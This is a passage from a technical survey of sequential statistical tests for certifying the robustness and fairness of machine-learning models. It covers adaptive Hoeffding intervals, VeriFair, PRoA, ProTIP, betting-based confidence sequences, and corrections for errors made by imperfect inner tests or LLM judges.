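| 800 | 0.087 | 710 | 0.048 | 679 |

The adaptive interval is about 1.8 times as wide as the fixed one, so it needs roughly three times as many draws to reach the same width. No model can pass before draw 146, even with a perfect record. A tester who only wants a lower bound can replace 24 with 12 in the formula, which moves the earliest pass to draw 136.

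After that, the number of draws depends on how far R is above the target. If the sample share stays close to R, a model with R = 0.95 passes after about 260 draws, one with R = 0.90 after about 600, and one with R = 0.85 after about 2,430. Halving the distance to the target takes slightly more than four times as many draws. Zhao and colleagues show that no such test can achieve a slower rate of growth as the distance shrinks to zero. In their experiments, the test used at most a tenth as many samples as two competitors with similar theoretical guarantees.

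For a model with R = 0.90, Wald's test with an indifference zone from 0.80 to 0.90 takes about 72 draws, an eighth as many as the adaptive interval needs. The adaptive interval needs more partly because it gives a stronger result. It holds for every value of R, so the tester does not have to guess how good the model is. The rest of the difference comes from the slack in Hoeffding's inequality, which Wald's test avoids by using the exact probabilities of the draws.

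The interval holds at every n, so it also holds for a tester who checks only after each batch. Zhao and colleagues give a separate bound for checks made at sample sizes that grow by a fixed factor. With their recommended factor of 1.05, this bound moves the earliest pass in this example from draw 146 to draw 145.

### VeriFair and the 80% rule

Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, brought the inequality into the verification of machine-learning models. Their tool, VeriFair, checks whether a classifier treats two groups of people alike. One of its specifications is demographic parity, based on a guideline from employment law by which the rate of job offers to minority candidates should be at least 80% of the rate for majority candidates:

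μ_female / μ_male ≥ 0.8.

VeriFair draws candidates from a specified population model, runs the classifier on them, and maintains an adaptive confidence interval for each group's rate. It combines the two intervals into a bound on the ratio of the rates and stops when that bound is tight enough to determine whether the classifier meets the fairness criterion.

Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that offers a job to anyone from one of the top five colleges or with more than five years of experience. In their population, experience averages 15 years for men and 10 for women, with a standard deviation of 5 years in both groups. The rule then accepts 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women, a ratio of 0.864, so it satisfies the specification. To establish this from samples, the lower end for women divided by the upper end for men has to reach 0.8. That happens when both half-widths are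 down to 0.035:

(0.845 − 0.035) / (0.978 + 0.035) ≈ 0.80.

With δ = 0.05 split equally between the two groups, this takes about 5,400 candidates from each.

The error level δ has little effect on the number of candidates needed, because it enters the formula through its logarithm. Bastani and colleagues set it to 10⁻¹⁰, which in this example raises the number of candidates per group only to about 14,600. At this error level, VeriFair checked a sketch classifier with about 16 million parameters in 697 seconds. Each run of such a classifier takes little computation, so thousands of draws are practical. The largest network in the benchmark of FairSquare, an earlier tool based on numerical integration, had 37 parameters.

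VeriFair has no indifference zone and, in principle, no cap on the number of samples, so it may never finish. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, no interval containing it can lie wholly on one side of the 0.8 threshold. Bastani and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with probability 1 in all other cases except division by zero.

### Rotations, blur and colour shifts

*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) applies the inequality to perturbations that a camera might cause, such as a rotation on a bumpy road. The tester sets a range, such as rotations of up to 35 degrees, and PRoA draws random changes from it. The target in the experiments is that at most 5% of the changes alter the label (R ≥ 0.95).

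PRoA checks how much the classifier's probabilities change instead of comparing labels directly. Let d be half the gap between the two highest probabilities on the original picture. A draw counts as harmless if no class's probability changes by d or more. This guarantees that the label stays the same, because the leading class falls by less than half the gap and any other class rises by less than half the gap. But the condition is stricter than necessary. If the classifier gives a picture the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then d is 0.15. A change to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 keeps the label and makes the classifier more confident, yet PRoA counts it as a failure.

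The share that PRoA measures is therefore at most R. A lower bound on this share is also a lower bound on R, so a certificate is valid. An upper bound on the share may be lower than R, so when PRoA rejects a picture, the picture's label may still be stable under more than 95% of the changes.

The first experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and three versions of one network. The table gives the percentage of images that PRoA certified at δ = 10⁻⁴ for two of these versions, one trained ordinarily and one trained on adversarial examples from the PGD attack.

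| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 35° | 32.0 | 15.4 |
| Change of scale, up to 30% | 67.1 | 35.9 |
| Saturation, up to 30% | 96.4 | 80.3 |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 30% | 84.1 | 35.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 3.4 | 18.8 |

Adversarial training helped only against blur. It had taught the network to withstand small changes to individual pixels, but that protection did not carry over to rotations or changes in brightness. The ordinary network classified 76.8% of randomly rotated pictures correctly, but PRoA certified only 32.0% for rotation, because many pictures keep their label under most rotations but not under 95% of them.

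A second experiment compared PRoA with SRC, an earlier sampling method, on 500 images with altered brightness and contrast, using δ = 10⁻¹⁰. PRoA reached its limit of 10,000 samples on only 14 images and decided 80 of the 82 that SRC left undecided. On 68 images, however, one method certified the image and the other rejected it. With error levels this small, chance cannot plausibly explain even one such conflict, so either the methods were testing different events or at least one relied on an assumption that did not hold.

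The experiments on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, show how much time early rejection can save. For a ResNet-50 network and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, PRoA took an average of 5,820 draws per picture for rotations and certified 54% of pictures. For blur, it took 2,420 draws and certified 17%. Blur took fewer draws because most blurred pictures were bad enough to be rejected quickly. By the formula, a certificate at these settings takes at least 6,900 draws, while a picture that passes PRoA's condition only half the time is rejected after about 84. A method with a fixed sample was faster than PRoA on rotations (12.8 seconds per picture against 15.8) but slower on blur (14.2 seconds against 6.7).

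### ProTIP's outer test

ProTIP's outer test uses the same half-width. It returns "pass" if the lower bound R̂ − ε(n) reaches b, and "fail" if the budget runs out first.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a target of 0.8 at three error levels. For one prompt, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and typos in 10% of the words, ProTIP passed the model after 70 to 100 perturbations. With typos in 20% of the words, it reported "fail", which agreed with a 1,000-perturbation benchmark that put R below the target. Over 107 prompts, the lower bounds for Stable Diffusion 1.4 were below those for version 1.5.

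Another ProTIP run passed after 78 perturbations, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with Hoeffding's inequality at three fixed sample sizes. The fixed test did not certify the model with 50 perturbations, gave much the same result as ProTIP with 100, and passed with 200, which is 122 more than ProTIP used. They acknowledge that the fixed test is better at 100, but point out that a tester can't know the right number beforehand.

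They also used the lower bounds to rank three spelling tools that correct a prompt before the generator receives it. Autocorrect did best overall on 36 prompts. The order does not depend on the inequality. After equal numbers of perturbations, the half-width is the same for every tool, so the tool with the most harmless labels ranks first.

### Can 78 perturbations be enough?

According to the table for the 80% target, no run can pass before draw 146, which conflicts with the results of 70 to 100 and of 78. Zhang and colleagues used several error levels, and the example settings published with their code have δ = 0.3, but a looser error level does not resolve the conflict. The next table, calculated from the published formula without any experiment, gives the first draw at which a model could pass if every label were harmless.

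| Error level δ | Natural logarithms | Base-10 logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 146 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 120 | 51 |
| 1 | 103 | 44 |

With natural logarithms, 78 perturbations give a half-width of 0.228 even at δ = 1, where nothing is guaranteed, so the lower bound cannot exceed 0.772. Any number of perturbations up to 102 is too few at every error level below 1.

ProTIP's results become possible if its logarithms are base-10. At δ = 0.05, a run then passes after 78 labels if at least 77 of them are harmless. ProTIP's appendix also suggests base 10. Its derivatives of the two half-widths contain the factor ln 10, which is correct only if "log" means the base-10 logarithm. It gives the slope of 0.6 · log(log₁.₁ n + 1) at n = 2 as 0.165, which is the base-10 value; the natural logarithm gives 0.380. However, the same appendix defines Hoeffding's error level as 2·exp(−2nε²), and solving this for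 ε requires the natural logarithm.

None of this proves which logarithm the experiments used. If the fixed sample of 50 was the start of the run that passed at 78, using base 10 throughout would not explain all the results. At δ = 0.05, that run had at most one adversarial label, so at least 49 of the 50 labels were harmless. Hoeffding's test in base 10 would then have passed too, but Zhang and colleagues report that it did not. A natural logarithm in Hoeffding's formula and a base-10 logarithm in the adaptive one would fit both results.

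The base matters because the proof works only with natural logarithms. Switching to base 10 divides the expression under the root by 2.3, which gives a = 0.26, while the theorem requires a to be above 0.5. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a walk with R = 0.8 is then certain to cross the boundary eventually, so on an unlimited budget a model just short of the target would almost certainly pass. On a realistic budget this is unlikely. With the base-10 formula and δ = 0.05, a model at R = 0.8 passes within 800 draws in fewer than one run in a thousand, because Hoeffding's inequality is very loose for shares near 0.8. If the experiments did use base 10, the proof does not cover their certificates, but they are probably not wrong more often than stated.

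The claimed saving is harder to defend. With natural logarithms and δ = 0.05, ProTIP can stop within 200 draws only if more than 97% of the labels are harmless, whereas Hoeffding's test with a fixed sample of 200 needs 90%. For most models that meet the target, the fixed test would need fewer samples.

A similar question arises for PRoA, which uses the same formula. At δ = 10⁻³⁰ and a tolerance of 5%, a certificate requires about 17,200 draws with natural logarithms and about 7,450 with base-10 logarithms. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend report certificates at this error level, but the only limit they state is 10,000 draws, for a different experiment. Either the runs that produced these certificates had a higher limit or they did not use natural logarithms.

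### What "fail" means

Suppose ProTIP's budget is 400 perturbations. For the prompt with 347 harmless labels out of 400, R̂ is 0.868 and the half-width at δ = 0.05 is 0.122, so the lower bound is 0.746 and the verdict is "fail". If R were 0.8, fewer than one in a thousand samples of 400 would contain 347 or more harmless labels, so a tester who had planned a single exact test at 400 would have certified this model. A "fail" at the end of the budget means that the tester has not shown R ≥ 0.8. There is no error probability attached to the claim that R is below 0.8. On this reading, the fixed test's verdict at 50 perturbations, which Zhang and colleagues call incorrect, was inconclusive.

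A valid rejection requires the upper end of the interval, R̂ + ε(n), to fall below 0.8. The tester can then stop and report that R is below the target. This adds nothing to the error probability, because the two-sided half-width already covers both ends. The 24 in ProTIP's formula widens the interval to cover the upper end, but ProTIP never uses that end. At δ = 0.05, it could reject after 100 perturbations if at most 55 were harmless, after 200 if at most 125 were, and after 400 if at most 271 were. A model with R = 0.6 would typically be rejected after about 150 perturbations, however large the budget.

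PRoA already works this way, reporting that robustness holds, that it does not hold, or that the result is inconclusive because the draws ran out. These outcomes are similar to the three verdicts of ProCerDCL. The inconclusive outcome is needed even with a large sampling budget. For a model with R = 0.81, the half-width must shrink to 0.01 before the interval clears the target, which takes about 63,000 perturbations.

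## Confidence sequences and testing by betting

With the adaptive Hoeffding interval, certifying R ≥ 0.8 takes at least 146 draws, even if every draw is harmless. A test based on betting can do it in 20 and still keeps its error level, whatever stopping rule the tester uses. It needs fewer draws because it uses the exact probabilities of yes/no data. These calculations assume that every label is correct.

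### Intervals that hold at every sample size

A confidence interval with limits L_n and U_n is valid at each sample size taken by itself:

Pr(L_n ≤ R ≤ U_n) ≥ 1 − δ, for every n.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one per sample size, that all contain R at once with the stated probability:

Pr(L_n ≤ R ≤ U_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, the key difference between confidence intervals and a confidence sequence is that the sequence has "for every n" inside the probability statement. A 95% confidence interval can miss the true value 5% of the time at each sample size, so if a tester checks at many sample sizes, the chance of at least one miss can exceed 5%. A 95% confidence sequence limits that chance to 5% across all sample sizes together. The adaptive Hoeffding intervals form a confidence sequence.

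Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that the guarantee covers any random sample size, including one chosen with hindsight. A tester can finish 1,000 draws and then report the interval from draw 640 because it looks best. For the same reason, the tester can keep the highest lower limit reached so far, so later unlucky draws cannot undo a certificate. If the intervals stop overlapping, Howard and colleagues suggest that the quantity being measured has probably drifted, as could happen if a company updated a hosted model during the test.

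Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that if a fixed sample turns out to be too small, the tester can't run another test, because the first one has used up the allowed error probability. With a confidence sequence, the tester can keep drawing samples.

A group sequential boundary allows early stopping but has the same limit. Its error guarantee holds only at the planned looks, up to a planned maximum, and those looks use the whole error level. ProTIP's inner test, for example, has no Type I error left for a sixth batch of pictures. A confidence sequence reserves some error for every later sample size, so its intervals are wider.

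### A bet against the null hypothesis

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build confidence sequences from an imaginary game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the next draws will be harmless, at odds that would be fair if R were exactly 0.8. Let X be 1 for a harmless draw and 0 for an adversarial one. Each draw multiplies the gambler's wealth by

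1 + λ · (X − 0.8),

where λ, between 0 and 1.25, sets the size of the bet. The gambler may choose λ from the earlier results but has to choose it before seeing the next draw.

The average factor is 1 + λ · (R − 0.8), which equals 1 if R = 0.8 and is at most 1 if R is lower. So if the null hypothesis is true, the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average under any betting strategy, and a large increase in wealth is evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

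Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, measures the strength of that evidence:

Pr(wealth ever reaches K) ≤ 1/K, if the null hypothesis is true.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching K, which happens with probability p. Wealth is never negative, so the average final wealth is at least p · K. That average is also at most 1, so p is at most 1/K. With K = 1/δ = 20, the tester can check after every draw, issue the certificate once the wealth reaches 20, and be wrong with probability at most 5%.

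This wealth is a likelihood ratio like the one in Wald's test. Setting λ = (r₁ − 0.8)/0.16 multiplies the wealth by r₁/0.8 after a harmless draw and by (1 − r₁)/0.2 after an adversarial one. Choosing the size of the bet therefore means choosing a guess r₁ for R. The table shows when the wealth reaches 20 for different guesses, first if every draw is harmless and then if the 7th and 18th draws are adversarial. The last row spreads the stake over all the guesses from 0.8 to 1.

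| Guess r₁ | Factor, harmless | Factor, adversarial | Draws, none adversarial | Draws, two adversarial | Wealth grows in the long run if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.0625 | 0.75 | 50 | 61 | R > 0.826 |
| 0.90 | 1.125 | 0.50 | 26 | 40 | R > 0.855 |
| 0.95 | 1.1875 | 0.25 | 18 | 36 | R > 0.890 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 14 | Never | R = 1 |
| 0.8 to 1, evenly | Varies | Varies | 20 | 41 | R > 0.8 |

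The gambler who guesses 1 bets everything on each draw and needs 14 harmless draws. An exact binomial test with its sample size fixed in advance also needs 14, because 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4% and 0.8¹³ is 5.5%. In both cases, one adversarial draw rules out a certificate. A model with R = 0.95 has a 51% chance of producing at least one in 14 draws.

With a more cautious guess, the wealth can still reach 20 after adversarial draws, but it takes longer to get there when there are none. Each guess also fails for some models that meet the target. If R is 0.85, a gambler who guesses 0.90 slowly loses money and will probably never reach 20. The wealth grows fastest when the guess equals R, which the tester doesn't know.

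### Spreading the stake

The gambler can avoid choosing by dividing the initial stake evenly among all values of r₁ from 0.8 to 1. Each part cannot grow on average under the null hypothesis, so neither can their sum, and Ville's inequality still applies. After h harmless and a adversarial draws, the total is a mixture of likelihood ratios:

W = 5 · ∫ [ r^h · (1 − r)^a ] / [ 0.8^h · 0.2^a ] dr, with r from 0.8 to 1.

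The 5 makes the initial stake equal to 1, because the range has length 0.2. If all n draws are harmless, the integral gives

W = 5 · (0.8⁻ⁿ − 0.8) / (n + 1).

This is 17.1 after 19 draws and 20.5 after 20, so the test stops at draw 20.

With adversarial draws, binomial probabilities at R = 0.8 replace the integral:

W = 5 · Pr(more than a adversarial in n + 1 draws) / [ (n + 1) · Pr(exactly a adversarial in n draws) ].

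In the run with two adversarial draws, the wealth is 2.15 after six draws and drops to 0.85 at the 7th. It recovers to 2.61 by the 17th and drops to 1.17 at the 18th. It then climbs to 4.6 at draw 30 and 18.7 at draw 40, and passes 20 at draw 41. An exact test that allows two adversarial draws needs only 30 draws, but the tester has to choose that number beforehand. A test planned for 14 draws would have failed at the 7th.

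If the share of harmless draws stays close to 0.9, the mixture passes after about 110 draws, compared with about 600 for the adaptive Hoeffding interval and 72 for a Wald test designed for R = 0.9. The mixture needs roughly 40 more draws than the Wald test but does not require guessing R.

Choosing the best guess after seeing the data would be quicker, but it isn't valid. After 20 harmless draws, the best guess in hindsight is 1, with a wealth of 1.25²⁰, or 87. In general, the wealth of the best guess in hindsight is exp(n · KL), where

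KL = R̂ · ln(R̂/0.8) + (1 − R̂) · ln((1 − R̂)/0.2)

is the relative entropy between the observed share R̂ and the target. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *An Asymptotic Law of the Iterated Logarithm for KL_inf*, study a more general form of this quantity. They prove that when the null value is the true one, n · KL keeps returning to a height of about ln ln n. That height has no upper limit, so a tester who chose the bet in hindsight would eventually certify a model with R = 0.8, given enough draws.

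### From a test to an interval

So far the gambler has bet against one value, 0.8. To get a confidence sequence, the tester runs a separate game against every candidate value m between 0 and 1, using the same draws in all of them. A candidate drops out once the wealth in its game reaches 20, and the interval consists of the candidates that remain. The true R is one of the candidates, and by Ville's inequality the wealth in its game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Only that game can cause an error, so the tester doesn't have to divide δ among the games.

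Spreading the stake in each game from m to 1 gives a lower limit only. After 20 harmless draws, that limit is 0.801. Spreading it from 0 to 1 gives limits on both sides and a simpler formula:

W(m) = 1 / [ (n + 1) · Pr(exactly a adversarial in n draws, if R = m) ].

The interval then contains every m for which this binomial probability is above δ/(n + 1). In the run with two adversarial draws, it runs from 0.763 to 0.999 after 41 draws. If no draw is adversarial, its lower limit passes 0.8 at draw 29. The nine extra draws are needed because the interval also has an upper limit.

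An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An e-process is a running version that has this property at every stopping time. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas define it as a process that, for each distribution in the null hypothesis, never exceeds the wealth of some gambler in a fair or unfavourable game. The gambler can differ between distributions. For the null hypothesis "R is at most 0.8", one e-process is E, the smallest W(m) over all m up to 0.8, which need not be any single gambler's wealth. If the null hypothesis is true, R is one of these values of m, so E never exceeds the wealth in the game for that value and reaches 20 with probability at most 5%.

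### Why the Hoeffding interval needs so many more draws

Hoeffding's inequality always allows for the most variable case, R = 0.5, where the variance of a draw is 0.25. The true variance is 0.16 when R is 0.8 and only about 0.001 when R is 0.999.

Voráček gives the correct scaling for the width of a good interval, which shrinks like √(R(1 − R) · ln(1/δ)/n) when the sample contains many adversarial draws and like ln(1/δ)/n when it contains only a few. In the second case, certifying the target b takes about ln(1/δ)/(1 − b) draws without a failure. A Hoeffding interval needs a number of draws that grows like 1/(1 − b)², so the gap between the two widens as b approaches 1.

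Suppose the tester wants to show that at most one perturbation in a thousand is adversarial, and every draw is harmless. After n draws, the exact test's lower limit on the harmless share is δ^(1/n), which reaches 0.999 at draw 2,995. The adaptive Hoeffding interval needs about 6.5 million draws, and a Hoeffding bound with its sample size fixed in advance needs 1.5 million. Most of the gap therefore comes from ignoring the variance, since allowing the tester to stop at any time adds only a factor of about four. At 30 pictures per label, the exact test requires about 90,000 pictures and the adaptive interval 195 million.

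The mixture passes after about 4,500 draws if the gambler spreads the stake from 0.999 to 1. Spreading it from 0 to 1 raises the number to about 12,400, because only a thousandth of the stake is then on values above the target. A tester who knows the target should therefore concentrate the stake above it.

### Widths and computing costs

The next table compares the main constructions at δ = 0.05. The figures come from the published formulas, and the two adversarial draws are again the 7th and 18th. The exact tests and the mixture give only a lower limit, while the other rows also give an upper limit.

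| Method | Target 0.8, none adversarial | Target 0.8, two adversarial | Target 0.999, none adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test, size fixed in advance | 14 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Mixture, stake above the target | 20 | 41 | 4,500 |
| Hedged betting | 22 | 40 | 4,900 |
| Empirical Bernstein, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas | 27 | 45 | 5,300 |
| Exact tests at draws 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 32 | 64 | 16,400 |
| Exact tests at every draw | 49 | 77 | 23,100 |
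| Empirical Bernstein, Howard and colleagues | 75 | 110 | 14,900 |
| Stitched Hoeffding bound, Howard and colleagues | 100 | 120 | 4.8 million |
| Adaptive Hoeffding | 146 | 166 | 6.5 million |

A union bound is the simplest construction to program. The tester runs an exact test at many sample sizes and divides δ among them, for example giving δ/(n(n + 1)) to draw n. Voráček tests only when n is a power of two and gives δ/(k(k + 1)) to draw 2^k, which improves the growth of the width from ln n to ln ln n. An interval remains valid until the next test, so the gaps between tests don't affect the guarantee, but they can delay a certificate. At the target 0.999, a failure-free run narrowly fails to earn a certificate at draw 8,192 and must wait until draw 16,384.

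Stitching also divides the error among blocks of growing length, as the adaptive Hoeffding bound does. Howard and colleagues use a straight-line boundary within each block and then cover the pieces with one smooth curve. For yes/no data, their half-width is

0.85 · √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / n ).

The better constants reduce the number of draws from 146 to 100 but leave the dependence on 1/(1 − b)² unchanged. Howard and colleagues recommend this bound only when a closed formula is essential. Their normal mixture, which the tester can tune to a chosen sample size, would need about 58 draws for the target 0.8. They prove that such a boundary can't be lowered everywhere without stronger assumptions than Hoeffding's. Even so, the normal mixture needs about 2.3 million draws for the target 0.999.

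An empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance by summing the squared differences between each draw and the average of the earlier draws. When every draw is harmless, this sum stays close to zero and the half-width shrinks like 1/n. The closed-form bound of Howard and colleagues gives a half-width of 14.9/n. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the size of the bet as the data arrive, which reduces this to about 5.3/n with their recommended settings. Their formula is over 500 times faster to compute than a mixture version of similar width, which requires solving an equation at every step.

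Kuchibhotla and Zheng tighten the tail bound. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities both rely on averages of an exponential function, which gives too much weight to extreme outcomes. Following Vidmantas Bentkus, they replace the exponential with a function that grows only quadratically. The resulting tail probability is at most e²/2, or about 3.7, times the best possible one for data with a known variance and upper limit. In a simulation with a fixed sample size and an allowed error rate of 5%, Hoeffding's bound failed 0.2% of the time, Bernstein's 0.6% and the Bentkus bound 1.4%. For estimating a mean to a given relative accuracy, the sequential version needed about half as many samples as its competitors. Their algorithm computes each bound in constant time, while a direct calculation takes longer as the sample grows. The method also needs an upper bound on the unknown variance, which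 it estimates from the data.

Hedged betting, introduced by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, splits the stake between a gambler who bets that R is above m and one who bets that it is below. To compute a full interval, the program must track both gamblers on a grid of candidate values. A certificate needs only the game against b, which takes one multiplication per gambler per draw. Some strategies choose each bet to maximize past growth, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas warn can be prohibitively slow. For an image generator, all of this computation takes very little time compared with producing the images. It matters more for a small classifier that the tester runs millions of times.

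### Scores between 0 and 1

For yes/no data, the mean determines the variance, so the likelihood mixture accounts for both. A tester might instead give each perturbation a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of pictures that still fit the prompt. If every perturbation scored between 0.85 and 0.95, the variance would be far smaller than that of yes/no data with the same mean. The mixture would remain valid, but methods that estimate the variance would give narrower intervals.

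Howard and colleagues simulated such differences with 1,000 runs of 100,000 observations. When 1% of the observations were 1 and the rest 0, the Hoeffding interval was far too wide, while the mixture and empirical Bernstein intervals were narrow. When the values were −1.408, 1 and 20, with 20 occurring 1% of the time, only the empirical Bernstein interval was both narrow and valid.

Putting the estimated variance into a formula for normal data failed to control the error in the 1% case. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers a guarantee that holds only approximately and relies on large samples. Its intervals scale with the estimated variance, so they are unsuitable for short runs near R = 1. If the first 20 draws are all harmless, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point R = 1.

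Ruf and Waudby-Smith (2025), in *Concentration inequalities for strong laws and laws of the iterated logarithm*, prove bounds that require only a finite variance and hold at all sample sizes from some m onward. This generality doesn't help here, because yes/no data and scores already lie within known limits. The bounds' error probability also includes a term of at least 262/m, so it can't be as low as 5% unless m is above 5,240.

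### When to plan the looks instead

Howard and colleagues acknowledge that group sequential methods give tighter intervals when the tester needs only a few looks and has a fixed maximum. Such methods often rely on a normal approximation, but for yes/no data the tester can calculate the error exactly. Consider a plan with two looks:

- After 20 draws, certify if none is adversarial.
- After 40 draws, certify if at most 3 are adversarial.

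The planned test has a 3.5% chance of falsely certifying a model with R just below 0.8 and a 44% chance of certifying one with R = 0.9. The mixture has only a 21% chance of certifying the R = 0.9 model by draw 40, because it needs 41 draws if two are adversarial and 50 if three are. The planned test is therefore better when the labels arrive in batches and the budget is firm.

The mixture is better when the tester doesn't know how many draws the model will need. If R is above 0.8, the mixture will eventually certify the model, while the two-look plan ends at draw 40 and fails to certify the model with R = 0.9 more than half the time. A tester can also combine the two by allowing the plan an error probability of 4% and the mixture 1%, which keeps the total within 5%. If the plan ends without a certificate, the tester can keep drawing until the mixture's wealth reaches 100.

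## When one uncertain test feeds another

The outer test calculations so far assume that every label is correct. ProTIP's labels, however, come from an inner test that misjudges some perturbations, and Zhang and colleagues use these labels in the outer bound without correcting for the errors. With the inner test's design values, a certificate for a target of 0.80 shows only that R is at least 0.71.

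### The share that the outer test measures

Let a be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless perturbations that the inner test labels adversarial. Let m be the miss rate, the share of adversarial perturbations that it labels harmless. The expected share of harmless labels is then

Q = R(1 − a) + (1 − R)m.

For ProCerDCL, Li and colleagues require that an input always gets the same label, whatever the tester has tested before. ProTIP's inner test doesn't meet this condition, because a second test of the same typo uses new pictures and may give a different label. If each test uses fresh pictures, the labels are still independent, and each is harmless with probability Q. The outer certificate therefore keeps its 5% error level, but it is a statement about Q. Solving for R gives

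R = (Q − m) / (1 − a − m).

ProTIP's design has a = 0.05 and m = 0.30. If both values hold exactly, Q = 0.80 gives R = 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. The two kinds of error cancel when R = m/(a + m), or about 0.86. Models with a lower R look more robust than they are, and models with a higher R look less robust than they are.

In practice the tester knows only that a is at most about 0.05, because that is the rate for a typo with no effect, and a typo that slightly raises the CLIP score causes fewer false alarms. A guarantee has to allow for a = 0, which gives R = 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. This is a lower bound because the inner test flags at least 70% of adversarial perturbations, so if it flags 20% of all perturbations, at most 0.20/0.70, or 29%, are adversarial. To certify R ≥ 0.80, the tester has to raise the outer target to 0.80 + 0.20 · 0.30 = 0.86.

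### Small effects and perfect models

A single test with ProTIP's error rates misses 30% of typos that lower the score by 0.5 standard deviations, 46% at 0.4, 78% at 0.2 and 89% at 0.1. If every typo lowered the score by 0.1 standard deviations, Q would be 0.89, and the model would pass even the raised target of 0.86.

The certificate must therefore include an effect size. With the target raised to 0.86, it supports the claim that at least 80% of perturbations lower the mean CLIP score by less than half a standard deviation. It does not establish how many of those perturbations have a smaller effect.

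False alarms can instead make a robust model fail. With a = 0.05, a perfectly robust model has Q = 0.95, so it can't meet a target of 0.99, and drawing more perturbations only makes it more certain to fail. Allowing for misses further lowers the highest target the model can meet. It can pass only if 1 − a is above b + (1 − b)m, which requires b < 0.93 for ProTIP's values.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

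Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen proposed the correction that now carries their name, which puts the observed share Q̂ into the equation for R:

R̂ = (Q̂ − m) / (1 − a − m).

On average over 36 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and typos in 10% of the words, ProTIP had labelled 266 of 400 perturbations harmless and 103 adversarial before the last look. The final share of harmless labels was therefore between 0.67 and 0.74. With the design values for a and m, the corrected share is between 0.56 and 0.68. For the single prompt with 347 harmless labels, the correction only moves the estimate from 0.868 to 0.873, because the errors nearly cancel at that share.

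If the tester knows a and m, the correction also works with early stopping, because it converts a lower bound on Q that holds at every sample size into a lower bound on R that does too. However, the correction makes the estimate less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/J², where J = 1 − a − m. For ProTIP, J is 0.65, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many labels.

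### Lessons from automated judges

Much recent work on the correction comes from language model evaluation, where researchers often use a second language model to judge the answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the same equation for Q. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, which is close to ProTIP's design. Such a judge scores a model with 50% accuracy at 60%, and one with 90% accuracy at 84%.

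A judge's error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of cases with trustworthy labels, and the correction can fail badly when that set is small or the judge is poor:

- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two rates rested on only 3 labels for a set of film data, and three of the four corrected values came out below zero.
- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction can't produce a positive estimate from no flags.

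*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a better basis. Its judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the analysis resampled these rates 10,000 times to include their uncertainty in the final intervals. It still had to assume that the rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs. That assumption is doubtful for typos, because the miss rate depends on the size of the effect, and typos may do more damage to one prompt than to another.

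Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the uncertainty into a test. Their null hypothesis is that a model's failure rate is at least some tolerance t. They convert t into the share of flags that the judge would produce at that failure rate, a + (1 − m − a)t. With t = 0.20 and ProTIP's error rates, this is 0.18. The test certifies the model if the observed share of flags is below

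0.18 − 1.645 · √( 0.18 · 0.82/n + t² · m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − t)² · a(1 − a)/n₀ ),

where n is the number of judged cases, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and successes in the calibration set. The second and third terms under the root account for the uncertainty in m and a.

Suppose a tester has reliable labels for 200 perturbations, 20 adversarial and 180 harmless, and the inner test flags 14 of the 20 and 9 of the 180. The model then passes if the inner test flags at most 51 of 400 further perturbations. If the error rates a and m were known exactly, the limit would be 59. The prompt with 347 harmless labels has 53 flags, so it would pass with known error rates and fail with estimated ones. Even with unlimited further perturbations, the limit would rise only to 14.0% of them, because the calibration set would still be small. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating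 the error rates the "Oracle Gap".

In this example, the tester would do better to ignore the inner test. For a model with R = 0.90, the combined test succeeds about 70% of the time, while an exact test on the 200 reliable labels alone succeeds about 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues also find that the direct test is better when the judge is poor. Their method suits judged labels that take little effort to obtain, as in their comparison of 100 human labels with 10,000 from a judge, rather than labels that each take dozens of pictures.

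The test's threshold uses a normal approximation with estimated variances, although Feng and colleagues claim that the test controls the Type I error in finite samples. If the inner test catches 90% of adversarial perturbations on average, it catches all 20 in the calibration set 12% of the time. The formula then uses a miss rate of zero with no uncertainty, which makes the test too lenient.

### Checking some of the labels

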